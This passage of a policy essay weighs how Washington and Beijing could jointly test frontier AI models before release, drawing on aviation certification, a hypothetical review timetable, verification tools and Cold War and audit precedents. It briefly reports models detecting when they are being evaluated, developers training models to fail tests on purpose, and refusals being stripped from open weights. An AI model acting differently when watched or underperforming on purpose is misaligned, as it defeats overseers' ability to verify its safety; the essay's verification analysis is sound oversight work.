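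They would still have to wait for a developer to publish the weights, as outsiders did for the two weeks when Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3. The results also go out of date quickly. By late November Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, so the summer's comparisons no longer covered either company's best model.

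Having the weights doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict either. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security firm Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That is a reason to test them more thoroughly, but it also means some American politicians might not accept a good score as proof of safety.

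Independent testers can't do this with closed models. If China closed its strongest models, CAISI would have to test them the way the Shanghai laboratory tests closed models now, through an online service with the filters on.

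## How would a review run, from notice to decision?

The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on have no means of enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). A review would need both, along with rules about who gives notice, who tests and who decides. The two countries have already written such rules for civil aviation.

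### What aviation regulators accept from each other

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) signed their current airworthiness procedures on 17 October 2017, replacing a 1995 set, according to Potomac Law's *FAA-CAAC Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness*. Under the FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017), the regulator in the country where a product was designed certifies it. The importing country's regulator then takes one of three routes.

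1. It accepts the certificate with no application at all. This covers minor design changes, some replacement parts and the engineering data behind repairs.
2. It issues its own approval on the strength of the other regulator's certificate, without any technical review.
3. It examines the engineering itself. If the other country has never submitted a product of that kind, the examination can cover everything. Otherwise it covers only the features that triggered it.

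Fifteen "safety elements" determine whether a product takes the second route or the third. They include a familiar technology in an unfamiliar role, an exemption from a standard, and a safety problem in similar products.

Under this arrangement, each regulator keeps its own rules but relies on the other's inspectors. A Chinese inspector can check a Chinese part against American requirements, and the FAA treats the finding as if its own staff had made it. Chinese testers could not do the same with the American benchmark for AI models, because it is classified.

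The regulators also trust each other more on some subjects than on others. The FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* lists the subjects on which it wants more assurance about Chinese certification, and the CAAC has a list for American certification. A regulator that wants to add a subject must show that it keeps finding gaps in the other's work, and the other must show that gaps have become rare to get the subject removed. The FAA's *Obtaining Certification Approval from China* points manufacturers to the Chinese lists, so they can find out in advance what is likely to cause trouble. The same method would suit AI, since the two countries might come to rely on each other's hacking tests long before their biology tests.

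The two regulators built this trust by evaluating each other's certification systems for several years before signing (FAA, 2018). The FAA also uses "shadow certification", in which its staff watch a foreign regulator certify a product under that country's own rules, to find out whether an agreement is possible. An AI version would cost little. CAISI staff could watch a Chinese laboratory run public tests on a Chinese open-weight model, and Chinese testers could watch CAISI do the same with an American one.

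The agreement has done less for whole new aircraft. China's C919 airliner began regular flights between Beijing and Ulaanbaatar on 12 August 2026 under an arrangement with Mongolia, without waiting for Western certification, according to Science and Technology Daily's *C919 Goes Global with Open Collaboration* (2026). European regulators have insisted on flying the C919 themselves. *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reported that the regulators' long test programme was nearly finished but that it was unclear when they might certify the aircraft. A new frontier model is more like a new airliner than a replacement part, so the two governments should expect to test each new model themselves for some time.

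### Which models, and how early?

Governments could decide which models to cover by the computing power used in training, a figure that developers know early and that is hard to dispute. But this rule would miss a small model that was good at hacking and include large models that were harmless. A test of ability, like the one in Trump's June order, follows the risk more closely, but a model must be tested before anyone knows whether the review covers it. Letting companies nominate their own models would be cheapest, but a company with a dangerous model would have the strongest reason not to nominate it.

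A combination of two triggers would probably work best. Developers would have to give notice of any model above a computing threshold, and either government could add a smaller model by name if a published test result justified the choice. Each government would need an annual limit on these additions, because it could otherwise use them to harass the other's companies.

Developers also update their models constantly. Reviewers could avoid assessing every version by adapting the aviation rules. Minor updates could go through without an application, but a new review would be triggered by certain changes, such as giving a model control of a computer, removing a filter or publishing a previously closed model's weights.

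The next choice is when to give notice. If a developer reports a model when training begins, testers have months to prepare, but a rival government learns what the company is building. Notice shortly before release reveals less but leaves testers less time, and it comes too late to prevent an accident during internal testing, like the one at Hugging Face in July.

Developers could instead give notice twice. When training ended, a developer would send a short message with its name, the planned release date and whether it intended to publish the weights. It would then submit the full application 30 days before anyone outside the company received the model. The American order also counts from first outside access, which for an open-weight model is the first download.

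### Who would test, and who could act on the result?

The home government could test its own companies' models and pass on the results, as aviation regulators often do. This is the easiest option politically, but the other side has to trust the results. Testing by the rival government gives better evidence but requires far more access. A joint team could settle disagreements about method as they arose, though each side would learn the other's techniques.

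The governments could also use outsiders, such as the authorised auditors in MacCarthy's certification plan or another country's institute. Neither government would then have to admit the other's testers, but both would have to trust the outsider. Britain's AISI has the skill, but it works so closely with CAISI that Beijing would hardly consider it neutral.

Whoever does the testing, the results have to reach someone who can act on them. This is difficult in both countries because of the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society's briefing describes. The table shows the people and agencies most likely to do each job, based largely on that briefing.

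| Job | United States | China | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead the talks | Treasury, under Bessent | Vice-premier He Lifeng, with the Commerce Ministry | Neither tests models or regulates them |
| Test for hacking ability | CAISI, with the NSA for classified work | Shanghai AI Laboratory and CNCERT/CC | CAISI and the laboratory can't stop a release, and the NSA is a spy agency |
| Test for help with weapons | CAISI, and the Energy Department's laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other members of CnAISDA | No known Chinese equivalent of the Energy Department's classified tests |
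| Act on a bad result | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The CAC, for public services | The American power is legally uncertain, and the Chinese one doesn't clearly cover weights |
| Resolve a deadlock | The White House | Cai Qi, whose party commission oversees the CAC | Neither is likely to attend the talks |

Bessent and He set up the dialogue together, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so they are the obvious people to lead the review. But the Treasury has little experience with AI, and Bessent's staff is small. The review would also depend on the trade talks they run, and the current trade truce has a January deadline, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

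CAISI would be the natural American tester, but its position is unsteady. Asia Society reports that in April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations, though it released three on Chinese models between July and September. Inside the White House, the National Cyber Director's office has been trying to take the lead on frontier models. The people Chinese testers dealt with in one review could be gone by the next, or no longer speak for the government.

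On the Chinese side, the Commerce Ministry has more power than the foreign ministry because it runs its own export controls, but the state planning commission can take over a sensitive case. Intelligence agencies would be awkward participants on both sides. Asia Society doubts that the NSA belongs in the early rounds, and the same reasoning would exclude China's Ministry of State Security.

For this reason the briefing suggests that nuclear, biological and chemical risks might be easier to begin with than hacking. Neither government wants other parties to gain those weapons, whereas American officials would have to discuss AI-assisted hacking with a government they accuse of breaking into American infrastructure. This is a fair point, but the weapons risks are harder to measure than the hacking risks.

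The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a coordinating group over several subgroups that would include technical officials and representatives from industry and cybersecurity. The governments could organize a review the same way, with Bessent and He at the top and a technical group of staff from CAISI and Chinese laboratories underneath.

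Even then, different people would have the technical skill and the authority to act on it. Each government could narrow the gap by naming one official with power over releases, at the Commerce Department and the CAC respectively, who must reply to every technical finding within a fixed number of days. This would be quicker than creating a new agency. Asia Society hopes the talks will push China to concentrate its testing in a few stronger institutions, but expects the whole process to take at least one or two years.

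### What testers receive, and how long they have

Testers could work from the developer's own documents and logs, which would burden the company least, but they could not find anything the company missed. Testers using the ordinary online service would see what customers see and would underestimate the model's abilities. Giving them a version with the filters off would solve that problem. A copy of the weights would let them go further, for instance by retraining the model to find out how easily its refusals can be removed.

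How much a developer stands to lose by handing over weights depends on its plans. A company that is about to publish them loses only a few weeks' head start. For a company with a closed model, the weights are among its most valuable property, and testing the model without exposing such secrets is a separate problem. American testers could therefore examine a Chinese open-weight model much more thoroughly than Chinese testers could examine a closed American one. An agreement that promised equal access would have to deal with that imbalance.

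Testers also have to confirm that the developer releases the same model they tested. If the weights are open, testers can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file, and anyone can check it against the published version. Testers can't do this with a closed model, because the company can change what runs behind its online service without any outward sign, so they would have to repeat some tests after release.

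The aviation timetable would be too slow for AI. The importing regulator has 10 working days to acknowledge an application and 30 to check it and ask for anything missing. On the second route, which has no technical review, it then has up to 35 more to issue its approval. That can add up to 13 weeks, while Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only about eight weeks after GLM-5.2 came out. The third route has no time limit.

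Testers can work faster than that, at least on hacking. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model did, but it left out some tests, so a month seems more reasonable for a fuller set. Trials in which people try to follow a model's advice on biology would take longer, so a review limited to one month would have to rely on automated substitutes.

A deadline needs a rule for what happens when it passes. Under the Gottheimer bill, a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, which would keep officials prompt. In a bilateral review, the same rule would reward a company that took three weeks to give the other country's testers a working login. The review period should start when testers have access rather than when the developer gives notice.

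### Who reads the report, and what follows from a bad one

A full report on a model that is good at hacking would partly be a guide to using it for hacking. A simple pass or fail would be safe to circulate, but nobody could check it. One compromise is to give the developer all the findings so that it can fix the problems, and give both governments only the scores, the test conditions and the threshold. The public could see whether the model passed. Both governments would also have to protect the report from requests under their freedom-of-information rules. The aviation procedures have a separate provision for this.

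Tests can also reveal flaws in other software, as OpenAI's tests of Astra did. If Astra's successor found an unknown flaw in an operating system that both countries use, the first government to read about it would have a new way to attack the other. Testers should report such flaws to the software's maker before any official sees them, and both governments would have to accept that their own security services would lose early knowledge of them.

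The simplest response to a bad result is for the two governments to discuss it and then each decide what to do. Neither would give up any sovereignty, but this would do little to restrain a company racing a competitor. A stricter rule would require the developer to improve its safeguards and have the model tested again, which works well for closed models but badly for open ones.

Reviewers could also recommend releasing the model only to approved users, the way Anthropic released Mythos. China would probably object if none of those users were Chinese, as was the case there. The strictest response is to block the release, which would be easier for the CAC than for American officials.

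### Why open weights have to wait

A company can withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but a developer can't withdraw published weights. People around the world share them within minutes, according to Tony Peng, an AI reporter quoted by MacCarthy. Reviewers can still help by testing a published model and telling software companies which flaws to repair first, but only a review before publication can keep a dangerous model out of circulation.

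Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 was a small, voluntary version of such a review. It was too short for an outside verdict, since CAISI published its results about three weeks after the delay ended. Under an agreed procedure, the developer would release the weights only after the report was published. This would probably delay Chinese companies more often than American ones.

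If a developer published a failed model anyway, governments would have to turn to hosts such as cloud providers and Hugging Face, as in MacCarthy's certification plan. A host could check for a certificate by comparing each file's fingerprint with a list of approved ones. But changing even one of a model's billions of numbers changes the fingerprint, and developers publish many modified versions of popular models. Certifying each version separately would overwhelm testers, while a single certificate for all of them would also cover versions whose makers had removed the model's refusals of harmful requests.

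A rule for hosts would still reach far more users than the measures Washington has taken so far. In October the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). That order covers government computers, while a rule for hosts would also apply to services like Microsoft's, which had already made DeepSeek's R1 model available to its cloud customers.

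MacCarthy answers the claim that a ban would only stop law-abiding users by comparing dangerous models to guns and child abuse images. Bans on those don't work perfectly, he argues, but they drive the trade underground and out of ordinary people's reach. The images are the closer comparison because, like models, they are files that anyone can copy. A ban might deter thousands of unskilled criminals who would otherwise try a convenient tool, but it would do little against a determined group that needs only one copy. Large models also need powerful servers, so cloud providers could also refuse to run banned ones, although they can't easily tell what a customer is running on a rented machine.

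MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach hosts and users abroad, and sees cooperation with China as the answer. The two countries' police already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. If American and Chinese hosts refused the same models, a developer would lose its two most obvious routes to customers. But China would then have to order its own companies to remove a Chinese model partly because it had failed American tests, which is close to the joint decision of level 5.

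### When the two sides disagree

In aviation, a dispute goes from the two local offices to the division directors, then to the heads of certification. If the regulators disagree about what a rule means, the one that wrote it decides. The procedures call for speed at each stage but set no deadlines. The FAA says that the importing regulator can challenge the other regulator's choice of route.

The first of these ideas would transfer easily. Testers would try to settle a disagreement themselves. If they hadn't done so after a few days, it would go to their directors, and then, if still unresolved, to Bessent and He or their successors. The rule about interpretation would be harder to use, because both countries would have written a joint threshold.

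The rule for what happens if the leaders still can't agree matters more than the earlier stages. In aviation, the importing regulator withholds its approval, and the aircraft can keep flying wherever other regulators allow it, as the C919 does. This fallback would work for a closed model, since each government can keep a foreign online service out of its market, at least for most users. It would not work for open weights, because people can download them without a regulator's approval.

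The governments could therefore choose different defaults for closed and open-weight models. A disputed closed model would go ahead under agreed conditions, since its developer could still withdraw it. A disputed open-weight model would wait for a fixed extra period, perhaps 30 days, and then go back to the leaders. Without a time limit, either side could hold up a rival's product indefinitely by refusing to agree. Beijing would probably point out that the extra wait fell mostly on Chinese developers, and might ask for better access to closed American models in return.

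Either country could also leave the agreement. The aviation procedures let a regulator withdraw on 60 days' notice, and approvals it has already given stay valid. An AI agreement could copy this clause, but a government angry enough to withdraw might not wait 60 days.

### A hypothetical: two models, one procedure

Everything in this example is invented, including the threshold. An American company has a closed model called Alder, and a Chinese company has one called Birch, whose weights it plans to publish. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory each send a team to test both models, and the teams share the work on one automated hacking test of 200 runs. A model fails if it completes the simulated attack in more than 10 per cent of runs in any form that users could easily obtain. With its safeguards off, each model succeeds in 60 of the 200 runs, so the two are equally capable on this test.

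| Day | Alder (closed, American) | Birch (open-weight, Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer applies to CAISI, which informs the CAC | The developer applies to the CAC, which informs CAISI |
| 3 | The Commerce Department licenses the Shanghai team to use the model | Chinese officials allow the developer to send the weights to both teams |
| 5 | Both teams get an online connection, with filters they can switch off | Both teams load the model on their own machines |
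| 5–18 | Safeguards off: 60 successes in 200. Safeguards on: 6 in 200 | Refusals removed: 60 successes in 200. Refusals intact: 8 in 200 |
| 20 | The teams sign a joint report, and Alder passes | The teams sign a joint report, and Birch fails because users could remove the refusals |
| 21–30 | Nobody disputes the result | The CAC objects that the developer is publishing Birch with its refusals intact. The testers' directors can't agree, and the case goes to Bessent and He |
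| 30 | The company releases Alder to the public | The weights wait another 30 days. The developer puts Birch online with filters, after a quick retest |
| 41 | A researcher finds a way past the filters. The company blocks all hacking requests the same day | The same trick works on the online version, and the developer blocks it too |
| 52 | Alder passes a new test and returns to normal | The online version does the same |
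| 60 | – | The leaders have to decide about the weights |

Chance is unlikely to explain why one result is below the 10 per cent limit and the other is above it. By the Wilson formula, 6 successes in 200 runs imply an underlying rate of about 1 to 6 per cent, and 60 successes imply about 24 to 37 per cent, so neither range includes the limit.

The two cases are hardest at opposite ends of the timetable. Alder is hardest on day 3, when American officials have to let a Chinese laboratory use an unreleased model with its filters off. If they refuse, the Chinese team can run only the test with the filters on and has to trust CAISI's score for the test with them off. After that, Alder is easy to manage, and even the failure on day 41 restricts the company's service for only 11 days.

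Birch is easy to test because its developer already planned to release the weights. The hard part comes after day 20, when a Chinese agency has to make a Chinese company hold back a model that passed with its refusals intact. The CAC's objection seems reasonable, but the rule covers every form of a model that users could easily obtain, which for an open model includes a version without refusals.

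If the developer instead ignores the wait and publishes the weights on day 30, CAISI warns the American hosts, which refuse the file, and an alert goes out through the two governments' incident channel. By then other people have copies, and some have removed the refusals, so nobody needs the trick from day 41. The developer's fix for that trick applies only to the online version. Software companies and network operators can still use the report to strengthen their defences, but they have had only ten days since the teams signed it.

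On day 60 the leaders could clear a weaker version of Birch for publication, or keep the full model available only online. They might find that a developer in a third country has meanwhile published an equally capable model. In that case, holding back Birch would lose the Chinese company customers and make almost no difference to an attacker.

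## How could each side check the results without giving up secrets?

David Sacks, a senior adviser to Trump on AI, argued in September against any deal with China to slow AI development. Contrasting AI with the Cold War, he told Fox News, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). But in April, Harack (2026) had written in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing government or company secrets.

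Sacks's objection is stronger against a slowdown than against a review. To trust a slowdown, Washington would have to know that no Chinese company was secretly training a stronger model, whereas a review mainly requires knowing that the results are true for the one model the developer has put forward. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), separates checking what a developer has declared from checking that it has left nothing out. A brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board includes the first task in its definition of verification, which covers independently confirming a model's capabilities and whether its safety testing was done properly (CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*).

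Even the modest task has four difficulties. Testers might learn how the model works. Their questions about weapons and hacking are also secret. The company might release a different model from the one they tested. A company or government might report only the results that suit it.

### Testing a model without learning its design

The simplest protection is to let testers query the model online without giving them its weights. Companies and testing institutes do this routinely. It protects a model's design less well than it seems to, because a developer can train its own model on a rival's answers. Washington already accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American systems. If a review ran AISI's simulated network attack 200 times, with the full allowance of 100 million tokens each time, testers could exchange up to 20 billion tokens with the model. The developer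 could hide the model's reasoning to make the answers less useful for training, but testers need that reasoning to check whether the model cheated.

Online access also limits what testers can learn. Baker and colleagues point out that testers can't see systems a company uses only internally. They can't tell whether a model is easy to misuse because someone removed its safeguards or because the safeguards were never good enough. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and send them more careful answers than other users get.

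Testers could work on the developer's premises, using machines with no outside connection, and take away only the scores. The Energy Department's classified tests of Anthropic's models show that a developer and its own government can do such work under strict security. No American or Chinese developer is known to have admitted the rival government's testers on these terms. The testers would also rely on the developer's machines, which could show them false results and record their questions.

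Confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips, is meant to protect both sides. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer and the testers agree on a program to run the test, and both read its code.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and the testers encrypt their questions. Only the agreed program, running on a particular chip, can unlock them.
3. The chip runs the test and shields the data from everyone, including the machine's owner.
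4. The chip adds a digital signature to the result, as proof that the agreed program produced it.

Each side then sees the result but none of the other's data. A pass or fail on each of 200 tasks contains at most 200 bits of information, whereas the weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits each, take up 8 trillion bits. The scores therefore couldn't be used to copy the model, though a cleverly written test might still reveal a small fact about it.

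Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of this technology, and AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation. But those partners had no reason to attack one another's equipment, and Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break current versions. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD.

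The origin of the chips is a bigger problem between these two governments. Chinese officials would have to trust a signature from an American-designed Nvidia chip, or American officials would have to trust one from a Huawei chip. Neither side could settle the matter by inspection, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

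### A room that neither side controls alone

Baker and colleagues describe a way to rely less on the developer's chips. The testers bring and guard their own computers, while the developer controls the room. The developer checks everything that leaves, searches people for storage devices, and if necessary lines the room with metal to block radio signals. The testers can trust the computers, and the developer knows that its weights are still in the building. These measures are ordinary, but rival governments have not yet used such a room to test a model.

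Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a neutral data centre that the governments would build, maintain and guard together. Developers would send in encrypted models, testers would send in secret tests, and only the results would come out. No such centre has been built. A review of a few models a year would need far less, perhaps one secure room in each country.

Another country could host the room. Britain's AISI is a partial precedent. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by the blogger tomsmilton, says it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. Beijing would probably object to Britain, so the host would have to be a country that works with both sides, such as Singapore. A developer would then have to worry about the host's intelligence services as well as the rival's. Baker and colleagues think developers might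 trust a third party more than a major power's own agencies, but that it would take longer to set up and know less. As a compromise, they suggest a national office could employ citizens of third countries.

Legal barriers may also get in the way before technical ones do. In June, the Commerce Department treated even remote access to Anthropic's models as an export, and it would be unlikely to be more lenient about sending the weights abroad. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI agreements, leaves legal and commercial barriers out of its analysis but notes that they may matter sooner than the technical ones.

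### Keeping the questions hidden

A good set of test questions about making a pathogen shows which steps experts consider difficult. A developer that sees the questions can also train its model to do well on them, or to fail them on purpose. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep at least part of their tests secret, even if they publish the methods. But if a government tests a model over an online connection, the developer's servers receive every question.

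Confidential computing would hide the test questions from the developer, but the developer would then have to accept questions it had never seen. These might be unfair, or designed to find out something other than what the testers claim. Baker and colleagues suggest that a program both sides have agreed on could let a test run the model without reading individual weights, and release only a pass or fail result. This limits theft, but a rigged test can still fail a good model.

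The testers could give the developer a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the question file that reveals nothing useful about its contents. If the testers later changed a question, the file would no longer match the string. The developer could then pick some questions at random for the testers to reveal. If 20 out of 200 questions were improper, revealing 20 would expose at least one improper question about 89 per cent of the time. This method would suit hacking tasks built on flaws that companies have already repaired, but not questions about nerve agents, because neither government would reveal even one good question on that subject.

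For weapons-related tests, each side could write its own questions and keep them secret. To check whether the two tests measured the same thing, each country could run its test on the same ten open-weight models and publish only the ranking. If the rankings nearly matched, it would be harder for one side to dismiss the other's poor score for an eleventh model as a trick. The two governments could do this now, since both have access to open-weight models. Similar rankings would not prove that the tests had the same pass mark.

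Harack and colleagues also want researchers to develop "meta-evaluations", which would check that a secret test does what its owner claims. Unlike a human inspector, an AI auditor could have its memory wiped after examining a rival's model or test. Both ideas are still mostly at the research stage, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear when AI agents will be reliable enough to act as auditors.

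### Is the released model the one they tested?

If a model's weights are open, reviewers can use the published file's fingerprint to check that they are testing the same file. A company with a closed model can publish a fingerprint too, but outsiders can't see which file its servers are running.

A chip with confidential computing could sign each answer to show which model produced it. Developers have already released a limited, open-source version of this. Alternatively, inspectors could save a random sample of the public service's answers and run the same questions again on the approved weights, in a secure room. Small differences in hardware and timing can change a model's output, so the inspectors would have to decide how much the answers may differ.

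Sampling would catch a large substitution quickly. If a company used an unapproved model for 5 per cent of its answers, inspectors who checked 100 random answers without error would find at least one from that model 99 per cent of the time. If the company used it for only 1 per cent, the chance would be 63 per cent, and inspectors would need to check about 300 answers to raise it to 95 per cent. The company must not be able to choose which answers the inspectors see. Its customers might object to foreign inspectors reading their conversations, but inspectors could mostly avoid this problem by posing as customers and checking the answers to their own questions.

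The fingerprint should cover the filters and settings as well as the weights. Otherwise, the company could remove a filter after the test and the fingerprint would still match. A model may also behave differently during testing, and no fingerprint can detect that.

Installing trustworthy signing hardware throughout the industry would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices attached to existing machines, such as monitors on the network cables between them, would be cheaper. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months of focused work to design, build and install, while Baker and colleagues warn that the most thorough ones would require new versions of the hardware next to the chips. A review could begin with sampling, which requires neither signing hardware nor attached devices.

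### What a company or government might leave out

A developer can mislead the other side without falsifying any results, by reporting only the best ones. If a model has an even chance of passing a test and its developer runs the test five times, there is about a 97 per cent chance of at least one pass to report. An easy remedy is for the developer and the testers to agree in advance on the list of tests and the number of runs, and to include every run in the report. Medical researchers register their trials for the same reason. Letting the other government choose some of the tests would help too.

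Governments can't share information that companies don't give them. American federal law doesn't require developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and September's White House accord sets no deadlines for telling regulators, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is working on a reporting system but isn't a regulator. CAISI's annual budget is only about $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI. In China, Delo adds, the specialist institutes can't demand to see a company's internal logs. A Chinese or American official might therefore give an incomplete report in good faith.

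Finding a model that nobody has declared is harder. Hidden models matter less to a review of public releases, since a company has to reveal a model to sell it, but they matter a great deal if a company or an army uses them in secret. The most common proposal is to track the chips, which are harder to hide than code because they are physical objects. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 200 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists this among the checks Washington could introduce to enforce its export rules, and suggests that they could also be a trial run for wider AI agreements. Beijing might be reluctant to adopt a system that began as a way to enforce American export controls.

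Researchers know less about how small a secret site could be before outsiders would miss it. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on one analysis, which found that outsiders could detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips. The analysis doesn't show whether they would notice a smaller facility, or one whose owner was trying to hide it. The survey also doesn't cover how Washington and Beijing would check that each other's governments were enforcing the rules at home, which is the question Sacks raised.

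Staff who work on the models are another source of information. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues argue that a secret shared by that many people is hard to keep if staff can report violations safely or inspectors can interview them. They consider these methods the quickest to set up, but say nobody knows how well they would work. AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a project. A Chinese engineer who reported her employer to American inspectors would be taking an enormous risk, and an American who reported to Chinese inspectors might be prosecuted. It would be safer for staff to report to their own government, but that government would then have to pass on the reports honestly to the other.

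### How ready are the methods?

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues roughly assessed how well governments could verify different kinds of agreement. They judged that governments could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks (close to level 1 on the scale), provided the sender accepted that the other side might misuse the knowledge. Governments could not yet verify rules about the computing done in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Verification of agreements on AI-enabled weapons was very limited and would still be limited after those five years.

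Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in chips, network monitors, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They gave no date for any of them, and judged that violators could probably get around the technical ones until researchers made substantial progress. Little money was going into that research at the time. Funders had given $4.1 million for one family of devices in 2024 and expected to spend another $2 million to $10 million on related work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also assumes strong political will, which Washington and Beijing have yet to show.

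*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western scholars, discusses approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. It describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

| Method | What it would protect or show | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Online access only | Keeps the weights from testers | In routine use |
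| Testing on the developer's premises | Keeps the weights and transcripts in the building | In use within one country, not between rivals |
| Confidential computing | Hides both the model and the questions | A pilot between partners; probably breakable by a hostile government |
| Fingerprints of weights | Show whether a published file is the tested one | In routine use for open files |
| Signed answers from a closed model | Show which model is running | Limited version available |
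| Re-running a sample of answers | Shows a substitution | Possible in principle, with unsolved problems against a skilled cheat |
| Jointly guarded data centre | Keeps both sides' secrets | On paper |
| Commitments to tests and runs | Show later changes or missing results | Mature mathematics, no known use between the two governments |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Might expose hidden models | Established in other fields; effect on AI unknown |

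Sacks is mostly wrong about reviewing open-weight models, since either side can repeat the other's tests. He is right that no tested system would let the two rivals check everything about closed models, though online access and sampling would already tell them something. His argument is strongest when a country wants to hide a project.

### The nuclear tests of 1988

American officials once had similar doubts about Soviet nuclear tests. In 1974 the two countries signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the Reagan administration would not ratify it without better ways of checking. Its experts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from the shaking they caused far away, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two, so an explosion that seemed to be 150 kilotons might have been anything from 75 to 300.

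In May 1988 the American and Soviet governments agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would set off one nuclear bomb at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the explosion there. The American explosion was in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Americans favoured measuring with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. Soviet experts preferred seismic measurements.

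The visitors could enter a secret site, place their own instruments close to the bomb and record the explosion, but they could not examine the bomb. Their cables might have picked up electrical signals that revealed something about its design, so the rules also restricted what the equipment could record. The governments kept the detailed data between themselves. Both methods worked, and the Americans now had an explosion of known size that helped them interpret seismic records from the Soviet site. The two sides signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

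The experiment tested the measuring methods rather than the bombs, and an AI version could do the same. Each country would offer one model it didn't mind exposing, and both countries would test both models with their own secret questions. If the results disagreed, neither country would have to ban anything.

But the size of an explosion is one physical quantity. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also took physical measurements, using neutron readings to tell one type of missile from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts everywhere would accept. A model's answers can also help the visitors train a competitor, whereas measuring an explosion doesn't teach them how to build the bomb. The rock under Semipalatinsk stayed the same from one test to the next,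 so one good measurement was useful for years, but a measurement of one AI model may be little help in judging its successor a few months later.

### The audit inspections of 2022

The United States and China have a more recent precedent in accounting. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. China had long refused to allow full inspections of auditors there, citing national security and sovereignty. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if the refusal continued for three years, and it later shortened the period to two.

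On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. By the American account, inspectors could choose any audit firm and any audit without consulting the Chinese authorities, see the complete working papers and interview staff. They could view some sensitive details, such as personal data, but not copy them. The Chinese regulator emphasized instead that the Americans would obtain documents through the Chinese side, which would also take part in the interviews.

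More than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They examined eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access. In reports published in May 2023, it found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. Beijing had resisted such inspections for more than a decade, but they continued after these unflattering results.

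AI reviewers could copy several of these arrangements. The inspectors chose the files, so an audit firm couldn't show them only its best work. They read the most sensitive material without taking it away, and they met in Hong Kong, under Chinese sovereignty but outside the mainland.

The auditors' case was easier for several reasons. The PCAOB was checking work against its own published standards, while the two governments have no common standard for dangerous AI. Working papers are records of finished work, so inspectors can read them without running anything. They are also rarely as valuable to a competitor as a model's weights. Most importantly, Washington could threaten to close its stock markets to about 200 Chinese companies. It has no comparable leverage over a developer that makes its money in China or gives its model away.

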